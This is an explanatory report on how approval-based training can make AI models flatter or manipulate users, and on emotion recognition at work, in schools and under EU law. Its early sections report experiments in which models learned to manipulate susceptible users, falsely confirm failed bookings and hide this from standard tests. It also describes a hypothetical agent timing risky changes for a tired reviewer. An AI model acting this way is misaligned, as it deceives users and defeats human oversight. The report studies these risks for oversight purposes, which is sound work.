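Companies train AI systems on people's judgements and rely on people to catch mistakes afterwards. Users press thumbs up or thumbs down, paid raters compare answers, and engineers approve or reject the work of AI agents. These judgements are a large part of human oversight, which is people's ability to evaluate, correct and stop an AI system. They work as oversight only if approval depends on the quality of the work, but people's moods can also affect what they approve.

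Suppose an engineer reviews an AI agent's changes to a payment program. In the morning she asks what each change does, but by six o'clock her messages are short and she approves most changes within a minute. An agent that noticed this pattern could submit its riskiest changes at six. If she expressed doubt, it could reassure her instead of running another test, and if confident summaries pleased her, it could keep writing them. In the company's records, these approvals would look the same as ones she had thought about.

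The evidence so far comes mostly from chatbots and their users, so the step to engineers and other supervisors is an inference.

### How training on approval can reward it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how companies train a model on ratings. (Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear.) The developer has the model write responses to a prompt. Reward signals then rate each response, for instance on whether it is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. An algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely, and the cycle repeats.

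Users may give a thumbs-up because they checked the answer or just because it made them feel better, and the rating doesn't distinguish between the two. If anxious users give more thumbs-up to reassurance than to accurate warnings, training on those ratings strengthens whatever in the network connects signs of anxiety with reassuring replies. This can happen without anyone building an emotion detector or deciding that the model should flatter anxious people.

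A hypothetical example shows when this increases user approval. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to flattery. They approve of 90% of flattering answers and 30% of honest ones, while other users approve of 20% of flattering answers and 80% of honest ones.

| What the model does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
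| Flatters everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Flatters only the susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The third policy gets the most approval, so training favours it if the model can tell the two groups apart. The developer would see average approval rise by 1.2 percentage points and might take that for an ordinary improvement.

Telling them apart is the hard part. Let $g$ be the approval gained by flattering a susceptible user and $c$ the approval lost by flattering anyone else. Flattering the users who show some cue pays only if the share of them who really are susceptible, $p$, satisfies:

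$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Here both $c$ and $g$ are 60 points, so more than half of those users must be susceptible. A cue that appears in half of the susceptible users would need a specificity of about 99%, far better than anything a face provides. Mild flattery annoys people less. If it lost only 5 points with other users and still gained 60 with susceptible ones, $p$ would have to exceed just 7.7%, and a specificity of 88% would be enough. Weak emotional cues are therefore more likely to lead to mild flattery than to extreme manipulation. If flattery pleases nearly everyone, $c$ is zero or negative, and the model does best by flattering all its users without reading anyone's emotions.

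### Models that singled out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training produces this kind of selective behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations started from about 128,000 invented situations of four kinds. Some users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs again, while others asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. A third group asked political questions, and a fourth wanted to book a ticket with a tool that always failed.

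Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political views. When the booking tool failed, users who wanted a ticket could not see the failure, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help. The researchers therefore repeated the first kind of conversation with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change after training, because the tests did not contain the cue that set off the behaviour.

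When the researchers let a model trained in this way reason in a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A reviewer reading that reasoning would have seen an explanation that sounded caring.

The cue in this experiment was a written description of the user's character, for instance as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rather than an emotion. Williams and colleagues got similar results when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible, so the model needed only some consistent difference between the groups. It is an inference that the model could learn as much from a passing mood. The researchers also set up the simulated users to reward manipulation, so the study shows how training on ratings that reward manipulation affects a model, but not how many real people give such ratings.

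There is some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluators' approval led models to mislead the evaluators about wrong answers to factual and programming questions. In their own simulations, Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour after training larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. About half a year after their paper came out, OpenAI had a related problem with a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

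### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

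The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also saw ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so in general. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

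OpenAI's checks before the release also failed. The model did well in automated tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

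The trial with users could not have been an independent check, because it tested for users' approval, which the model had been trained partly to win. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the product, and the model passed. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source, and OpenAI gave it less weight.

OpenAI's account doesn't show that the model was reading individual users' moods. If most people like a little flattery, training on their ratings would produce a model that flatters everyone alike. The descriptions of fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions suggest that its replies followed what users expressed, but a model can do that by continuing in the tone of the conversation. The cause is also uncertain, because OpenAI combined several changes and called its explanation an early assessment.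 The case is much stronger evidence that user approval can mislead a company than that emotion reading was the cause.

OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but its pre-release checks covered neither. The company wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A fault that affected 2% of them, as in the 2024 experiment, would have reached 10 million people.

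### Warm models and sad users

Companies also train models to sound warm, which many users want. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) measured how this affects accuracy. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with chatbots and rewrote each chatbot reply to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked the warm and original versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

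The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but its main statistical estimate of the average increase is 7.4 points.

The researchers also added sentences to the questions so that the user expressed a feeling, described a relationship with the model or stated a false belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

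| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference. So a warm model's accuracy fell most when the user was sad or mistaken, and a sad person with a medical question especially needs a correct answer.

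Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. When two models were trained on the same conversations in a cold, neutral style, the change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point drop. Instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently.

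This experiment is closer to emotion reading than the other two because the researchers changed only the emotional cue, and the model's accuracy changed with it. However, the user stated the feeling outright, so the result is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has to infer sadness from a few flat sentences. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that warmth and sadness together produce worse answers, but they collected no approval ratings and did not test whether sad users prefer those answers. If sad users do prefer them, training on their ratings would make the problem worse.

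### Using the same ability for oversight

A company can also use a system that identifies susceptible users to decide whom to protect. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are at risk of being manipulated, and a detector flags half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 100 users at risk and 98 others. About half of the flagged conversations reviewers read would then involve a user at risk, compared with about one in 50 if they picked conversations at random. They would still miss half of those at risk. Extreme flattery became worthwhile at this same level of accuracy in the earlier example, so a detector accurate enough to help a manipulator can also help reviewers.

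Such flags would help with the weakness that Williams and colleagues found in standard tests. A fault that affects 2% of users almost disappears in an average over everyone, but it is obvious in a sample of users who seem distressed or dependent. The peer-support company Supportiv already uses its classifier's alerts in a similar way.

Reviewers can also look for manipulation in what the model writes. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, recognised open encouragement of harmful behaviour but often missed subtler tactics, such as talking a user out of a booking. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well the attempts work, since more attempts often don't bring more influence. Emotion patterns inside a model could provide further warnings, since Anthropic found that one of them could increase cheating without any sign in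 the text.

Whether such readings help or harm oversight depends a good deal on who receives them. Software could detect from the engineer's typing in the first example that she was tired, and hold her approvals until the next morning. If the agent she reviews knew this too, it could time its requests for when she was less likely to catch problems. Companies can fairly easily keep camera and keyboard data from the agent, but it could still infer her state from her messages, which it has to read to do its work.

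### Protecting ratings from emotional influence

One safeguard is to have someone other than the user rate the conversation from a transcript. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will later judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general, such as sounding confident. The protection disappears when raters chat with the model themselves, as they do in some training schemes, because the conversation reveals information about them. But raters who only read transcripts can't ask follow-up questions, so they may miss errors that such questions would have exposed.

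Delayed ratings can also capture problems that users discover only after a conversation ends. If a chatbot falsely confirms a flight, the user's immediate rating would reward the mistake, but a rating the following week, after the user has found out at the airport, would penalise it. However, fewer people answer questions about last week's conversation, and those who do may be the angriest or the most attached to the chatbot. Some harms, such as growing dependence, could also make the later rating more favourable.

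Developers can add an independent judge that removes bad conversations from the training data even if the user liked them. When Williams and colleagues tried this with a second language model, it often reduced harmful behaviour, but the booking assistant switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to steering users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training data helped less. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples, the harmful behaviour barely declined, while scores on standard safety tests improved, so a company that looked only at those scores would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

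Tests that vary the emotional cue need comparatively few resources. A tester asks the same questions with and without a sentence such as "I've been feeling really low" and compares the error rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 20% to 25%, the tester would need roughly 1,100 questions in each version, or fewer if the analysis pairs the two versions of each question. Ibrahim and colleagues used 1,625. The method detects only the effects of cues that testers include, and a model could respond to others, such as typing errors late at night. Testers can find more of these cues by drawing test cases from real training conversations, which usually only the developer has.

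After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider an early trial with volunteers, and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. The last measure matters most for human oversight because it could let testers' judgement outweigh users' approval. It is also the easiest to abandon under commercial pressure, because the company would have to hold back a product that its customers seem to like.

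### Manipulation in safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model has one. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks treat manipulation quite differently.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. Google would then release the model publicly only after an internal body had reviewed the safeguards and a written case that the remaining risk was acceptable. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for the model's files because it believes this kind of harm develops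 slowly and society can defend itself.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion, which an earlier version had included, and now tracks three other kinds of dangerous ability. OpenAI said that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and often needs solutions at the level of society. Thezvi, who quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found it unconvincing. OpenAI planned to rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models, according to Fortune (2025). The new version is dated 15 April 2025, ten days before OpenAI finished releasing the flattering GPT-4o update.

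Manipulation returned in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The document lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI divides the other three risks into tiers of increasing ability but sets no tiers for manipulation, and it prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The older framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach, though Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it in August 2026.

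Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of the most advanced models who sign the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. Its drafters expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

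| Document | Status of manipulation | Threshold | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | A form of misuse | One exploratory level | Tests before release |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not tracked | None | Terms of service and monitoring of use |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | A systemic risk | None yet | Monitoring after release |
| European Commission's code | One of four risks to assess | Each company sets its own | Assessment before release, then monitoring |

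OpenAI's newer document does not fit the code well. OpenAI presents it as its public summary for the code, but estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks and describes its method for manipulation as early-stage. The Commission's AI Office can now press companies on this. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement of the rules for advanced models, including those on harmful manipulation, was due to begin on August 2.

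OpenAI has a reasonable argument for monitoring after release. An influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and repeated messages, which a laboratory test can't fully reproduce. The argument is weaker for a model that flatters sad or tired people, because a developer can test for that before release by changing one sentence in a question.

Neither company's definition of manipulation fits this second problem well. Google counts manipulation as misuse, in which a hostile person uses the model to cause harm, but in the 2024 experiments the model learned from ratings to manipulate, with no such person involved. Google's separate threshold for models that could get around basic oversight might cover an agent that exploits a reviewer's fatigue. OpenAI's definition is broader, covering any "strategic distortion of human behavior", but its examples are influence operations, election interference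 and other coordinated campaigns. The EU code may cover more because, according to CSET, providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider or the AI Office could choose to treat emotional dependence among millions of users as a public health risk.

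## Emotion recognition in workplaces and schools

Unlike shoppers who dislike how a website treats them, employees and pupils mostly can't go elsewhere, and the organisation that reads their mood may also decide their pay, promotion or grades. Some of the best-known tools for workplaces and schools don't infer emotion, and others exist only as patent applications.

| Tool | Input | Output | Possible consequence | Status |
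|---|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue video interviews | Facial movements, speech and answers | Applicants sorted into tiers | Rejection at the first screening | Facial analysis ended in March 2020 |
| Cogito call coaching | Voices on customer calls | Live prompts and a report to supervisors | Supervisors see who needed most prompting | Used at two insurers, according to unions |
| Burger King's Patty | Polite phrases at the drive-through | Friendliness information for managers | Coaching | Trial in 500 restaurants in February 2026 |
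| Hangzhou classroom cameras | Faces and posture | Each pupil's expression and behaviour | A teacher steps in | Used in 2018 |
| Framery phone booths | Heart rate and breathing | Measurements meant to help prevent burnout | Unclear | Experiment reported in 2024 |
| Snap's staff monitoring | Faces and voices | Entries such as "stress" or "disrespect" | Layoffs and promotions | Patent application |

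### Scored video interviews

HireVue sells software that large employers use to screen job applicants, who record answers to a fixed set of questions. The software previously analysed facial movements, such as smiles and furrowed brows, along with speech and answers, according to SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff. It used these features to estimate how well an applicant would do the job, without reporting whether the person was happy or nervous. It usually presented applicants to the employer in tiers.

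EPIC, an American privacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about these assessments. According to EPIC's *Consumer Cases* page, HireVue claimed to collect "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview and to reveal traits such as "emotional intelligence". EPIC (2021) argued that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021. *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021) explains that the company did so because, for most jobs, visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did, and it added no significant predictive power once the software had analysed the applicant's words. Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, told SHRM that facial movements had correlated with performance in some customer-facing jobs, where smiling might matter.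 The chief executive, Kevin Parker, added that the feature wasn't worth the public concern it caused.

The two reasons are related, since a company has little incentive to defend an unpopular feature that barely improves its product. In giving them, HireVue did not concede that faces are a poor guide to emotion. The change also did not help earlier applicants, whose results may have depended partly on expressions that HireVue later decided it did not need.

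HireVue now scores only what applicants say. According to its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), software transcribes each answer, a language model turns the transcript into numbers, and another model, trained on experts' ratings of similar answers, scores those numbers for a competency such as adaptability. The statement rules out scoring "facial expressions, body language, their background and surroundings, or tone-of-voice". In early 2021, pauses and tone were still small factors in its scores.

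HireVue's assessments still cover emotional qualities. The company sells a game that uses pictures and adjectives to measure personality traits, including emotional stability, and gives compassion as an example of what an employer might test in nurses. These are lasting traits, not passing moods, but an employer could still reject an applicant because of them.

HireVue argues that its interviews are fairer than human ones because every applicant gets the same questions and the same scoring, whatever the time of day or the interviewer's preferences. It also checks its scores against an American guideline called the four-fifths rule. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should pass. This is a useful check for discrimination, but a lottery would normally satisfy it, so it can't show that the software picks better employees. Consistent scoring also means that a fault in how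 the software handles a way of speaking affects everyone who speaks that way, at every employer that uses the same model, rather than just the applicants a tired interviewer sees that day.

The outside evidence is limited. An audit that HireVue commissioned found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but the auditors examined one representative use, not all the company's algorithms. HireVue also reports that 80% of 1.5 million applicants who gave feedback enjoyed its AI-scored assessments, but this is little evidence that the scores were right.

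### Call centres and drive-throughs

In some call centres, software analyses the worker's voice during a call and prompts them to sound happier or more empathetic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a bill on workplace surveillance, describes this coaching and quotes the bill's sponsor, a federation of labour unions. The federation names the insurers MetLife and Humana as users of software from Cogito, now part of Verint, and says supervisors received a report showing which workers had triggered the most prompts. The federation was campaigning for the bill, so its account is not neutral.

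The employer here wants to control the emotion workers express. It may not care whether a worker is cheerful, as long as the customer hears a cheerful voice. Differences between what people feel and what they show therefore matter less than in most uses of emotion recognition, but the software can still misjudge how a voice sounds.

The report to supervisors is riskier than the prompts. Suppose two equally good workers each take 60 calls a day, and the software wrongly prompts one on 2% of calls and the other, who has a naturally flat voice, on 5%. After 20 working days, the first has 24 undeserved prompts and the second has 60. Either worker can ignore a bad prompt during a call, but in the monthly report the second seems to need two and a half times as much correction. Collecting more data would make this false difference look more certain, because the errors come from her voice and don't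 average out.

Burger King's headset assistant, Patty, uses a much simpler signal. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that Patty can track when workers use words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share this with managers. Patty also answers questions about recipes and warns when the drinks machine is running low. Deseret News (2026) adds that it listens only while a customer is at the drive-through.

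Press accounts differ on whether Patty rates individual workers. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* describes it as scoring workers on friendliness, but Burger King told Durbin, "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts." According to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*, managers can ask how friendly their restaurant is. Both descriptions could be partly right if the company collects data that identifies individuals but shows managers only the total for the restaurant.

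Counting polite words is not emotion recognition, since a worker who says "thank you" resentfully gets credit, while one who warmly greets a regular customer by name may not. The Shortcut reports that Burger King is also working on capturing tone of voice, which would bring Patty much closer to judging emotion. Other chains may follow. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), citing a report by the news site Capital & Main, describes fast-food companies as increasingly using AI to track workers' performance and evaluate how they treat customers.

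### Mood monitoring and patents

Office software can also analyse what staff write to one another. Teramind, a monitoring company with more than 10,000 clients, lets employers set alerts for "toxic communication tone or language", according to an article that the California committee quotes. Framery, which makes office phone booths, has experimented with tracking the heart rate and breathing of people inside them. Fortune (2024) reports that the company said it wanted to reduce burnout.

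Safety products are further along. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes truck cameras with software from Visage Technologies that checks the driver's face for signs of fatigue or lost concentration. The mining supplier Wenco sells a headband that estimates alertness from brain waves. Fatigue is easier to connect to a specific danger than anger or a bad attitude is.

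The Daily Upside reports that Snap applied to patent a system that would log workers' emotions as "work quality parameters", including "tiredness, negative attitude to work, stress, anger, disrespect". Employers could use the log to decide whom to lay off or promote. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) names Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work.

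Meta has applied to patent a wearable device that would build an emotional profile of its user over time, according to eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions*. The device is meant for personal coaching, not for managers. Meta says of its application that a patent gives a company rights over an idea but does not require the company to build it.

InternetUA cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that about 60% of large companies use software to monitor staff. The estimate covers tools that record keystrokes, screens and location, so it doesn't show how many employers use emotion recognition.

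### Classrooms

In May 2018, news media reported that a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, had installed cameras that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds. The system, by the camera maker Hikvision, sorted expressions into categories such as happy, sad, angry and surprised, and logged behaviour such as reading, writing and slumping on the desk. The school said the system would help teachers notice who wasn't paying attention.

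It is fairly easy to check whether a pupil is slumped on the desk, but harder to tell whether a frowning pupil is upset or working hard on an equation. The evidence on facial expressions gives little reason to trust a camera system to tell the difference, whereas a teacher who knows the pupil can ask.

Teachers have a better case for such software in online lessons, where they can't look around the room. In 2021, CNN described 4 Little Trees, a Hong Kong program that read pupils' faces through their webcams while they studied at home. Its maker claimed pupils who learned with it did 10% better in exams. But the program also tracked pupils' answers and adapted exercises to the gaps in their knowledge, which could raise marks without any emotion reading. A fair test would give two groups of pupils the same adaptive exercises and turn on the camera for only one group.

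### Effects on the people monitored

In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers about emotion recognition by employers. The workers saw it as a deep violation of their privacy. The study also found that workers may fake emotions for the system, both to meet the employer's expectations and to hide their real feelings. Fifteen interviews can't show how common such reactions are, but the second finding suggests that monitoring may make the data less reliable, because a smile is weaker evidence of happiness when workers may be faking it.

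The psychologist Tara Behrend, cited by InternetUA, likewise warns that workers may start controlling their facial expressions, which distracts them from their work, and that constant observation can add to anxiety and burnout. Monitoring may have had a similar effect at a school in Hangzhou, where one pupil told reporters that they no longer dared to let their mind wander. The school might consider that a success, but pupils can look attentive without learning.

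The evidence on measured effects comes from research on electronic monitoring in general. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and a small increase in stress (a correlation of 0.11). If half the workers were monitored, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56% of the time. Emotion recognition could be worse than average monitoring because it is more personal, but this analysis can't show whether it is.

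The same research found that workers have better attitudes when monitoring is open and less invasive. Benjamin Granger of the survey company Qualtrics similarly argues in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that secrecy turns listening to employees into monitoring them. But openness may not be enough to make people accept emotion recognition at work. About 70% of people in a Pew Research Center survey opposed it, according to InternetUA.

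### Employers' reasons

Business groups that opposed the California bill gave the committee a list of uses they considered legitimate, including tools that detect shouting or calls for help, in-vehicle tools that detect unsafe driving, and tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The campaign group Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, expected business groups to raise special cases that sounded convincing, and argued that other methods would work just as well in all of them.

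That argument goes too far for calls for help, since someone under attack may not be able to reach an alarm button. But several of the listed uses need no judgement about emotion. A microphone can detect a shout without software classifying the person as angry, and a sensor can detect a lorry drifting out of its lane whatever the driver's mood. An employer that detects only such events gets much of the safety benefit and makes fewer doubtful claims about people's minds.

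The well-being argument is weaker. An employer that wants to know whether a department is burning out can ask the staff directly in an anonymous survey, without recording anyone's pulse. If it still prefers sensors, averages over many people are more informative than individual readings and do less harm when wrong. The California committee considers it an open question whether the tools it examined work as advertised.

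### Refusing and contesting a reading

Few people can refuse monitoring if they would lose their job for it, and pupils can't usually choose another classroom, so their agreement is weak evidence that they accept being monitored. Those monitoring them may also have opposing interests. The union federation told the California committee that Perceptyx, which analyses employee surveys, had claimed it could create a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to unionise. A worker who reports low morale in the hope of better conditions may not expect the answer to be used that way.

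A wrong reading is also hard to disprove. A colleague or a train ticket may show that a time clock was wrong to record someone as late, but when software records someone as disrespectful or disengaged, the main evidence against it is that person's own account. Employers buy such software partly to avoid relying on what people tell them.

Responsibility can also be split between the vendor and the employer. HireVue tells applicants who want to challenge a hiring decision to contact the employer, because the employer makes the decision. This is reasonable in principle, but the employer didn't build the scoring model and may not be able to explain it. When critics called for more openness in 2021, Parker answered that publishing the algorithms wouldn't help, because the company had thousands of customised models. Applicants can receive a feedback report, but they can't tell from a summary of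 a score whether the software analysed an answer incorrectly.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and AI companies' rules

Microsoft once advertised its software as detecting emotions that the face communicates universally. In June 2022, it closed the emotion-detection feature of its Azure Face service to new customers and gave existing ones until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft cited privacy, the "lack of consensus on a definition of 'emotions'" and the inability to generalise the link between facial expression and emotional state across uses, regions and groups of people. It also warned that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. These objections, unlike HireVue's, apply even if a customer finds the feature useful.

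Despite the withdrawal, Microsoft kept emotion recognition for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app for people with impaired sight. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the withdrawal covered only the Azure Face service and that the company had promised only careful analysis of its other emotion-reading systems.

Microsoft's later rules for customers are broader. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for business AI services forbids attempts to infer emotional states from people's "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics", such as facial expressions or speech patterns. This clause applies beyond workplaces and schools. A separate clause lets customers detect the position of a mouth, including a smile or a frown. A shop could therefore count smiles, but reporting them as happiness would break the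 rules.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "inference regarding an individual's emotions in the workplace and educational settings", except for medical or safety needs. OpenAI's customer guidance on European Union law lists nearly the same practice as banned. The clause in the usage policies isn't limited to faces, voices or other bodily signals. As worded, it also covers a manager who pastes an employee's emails into ChatGPT and asks whether she is angry, which the European ban would not cover.

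Anthropic forbids using its models to track a person's "emotional state" without consent, according to Gizmodo, which quotes the rule from a section on surveillance and law enforcement. Requiring consent protects people less at work, where they are less free to refuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also allows the company to adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers.

All these rules are terms between a company and its customers. OpenAI can cut off a customer that breaks them only if it notices, and a worker whose emails a manager has analysed may never find out. The limits of the rules will also need interpretation. Patty runs on an OpenAI model, and counting "thank you" doesn't involve inferring anyone's feelings. If Burger King has Patty assess tone of voice too, OpenAI will have to decide whether judging that a worker sounds unfriendly counts as inferring an emotion.

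## European Union law: what is banned, restricted and disclosed

Under the European Union's AI Act, an employer may not use software to detect anger in an employee's voice, but a shop may use the same software on a customer. The shop must tell the customer about the software, which from December 2027 must also meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. These rules cover only systems that work from biometric data, which includes the face, the voice and typing rhythm but not the content of a written message. Two other bans, on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, apply whatever data a system uses.

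The Act calls the party that develops or markets an AI system its provider, and the party that uses it professionally its deployer.

| Rule | Where it applies | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition, Article 5(1)(f) | Work and education | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Everywhere | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
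| Duty to inform, Article 50(3) | Wherever emotion recognition is legal, except in some police work | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements, Annex III | Wherever emotion recognition is legal | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |

### How the ban came about

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not ban emotion recognition at work, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote in a joint opinion that using AI to infer emotions was "highly undesirable and should be prohibited". They wanted exceptions only for certain well-specified uses, such as health or research, according to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*,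 an analysis of the ban by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled on a ban that covers only work and education. They gave their reasons in recital 44 of their *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Their scientific reason was that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies. The recital lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings of emotion recognition. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three criteria, and a fourth, to facial expressions in 2019.

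The legislators were also concerned about discrimination, intrusion and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils. This imbalance can explain why the ban covers only work and education, whereas the scientific objection applies just as much in a shop or a police station. Better software would not remove the case for a ban, because a manager who could reliably tell which employees were angry would have even more power over them.

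### What counts as inferring an emotion

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans marketing, supplying or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The article doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission applies the ban only to systems that infer emotions from such data, because the Act defines emotion recognition systems that way.

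The European Commission explained how it interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the Act's bans narrowly because they carry its highest fines, but it reads "emotion" and "workplace" broadly and the exceptions narrowly.

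The table gives the Commission's view of some boundary cases. Other laws may still forbid a practice that falls outside this ban.

| Practice at work or in education | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often TV presenters smile | Outside the ban | A smile is only an expression |
| Inferring from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Ban applies | The system infers an emotion |
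| Detecting a pilot's or driver's fatigue | Outside the ban | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Reading job applicants' emotions | Ban applies | Hiring counts as work |
| Inferring emotions from typing rhythm | Ban applies | Typing rhythm is biometric |
| Inferring the tone of an article from its text | Outside the ban | Text is not biometric |
| Tracking students' eyes to catch cheating | Outside the ban, unless the system also detects anxiety | Gaze alone is not an emotion |
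| A language app that reads emotions | Ban applies if an education institution requires the app | Private study is not an education institution |

The distinction between detecting a smile and inferring happiness follows the difference between expressed and felt emotion. A provider can't avoid the ban by calling its output an "attitude", because the Commission treats an angry attitude as an emotion too. But the ban covers the inference only when software makes it, so a manager who receives a report that one cashier smiled 40 times today and another four times can still conclude that the second is unhappy.

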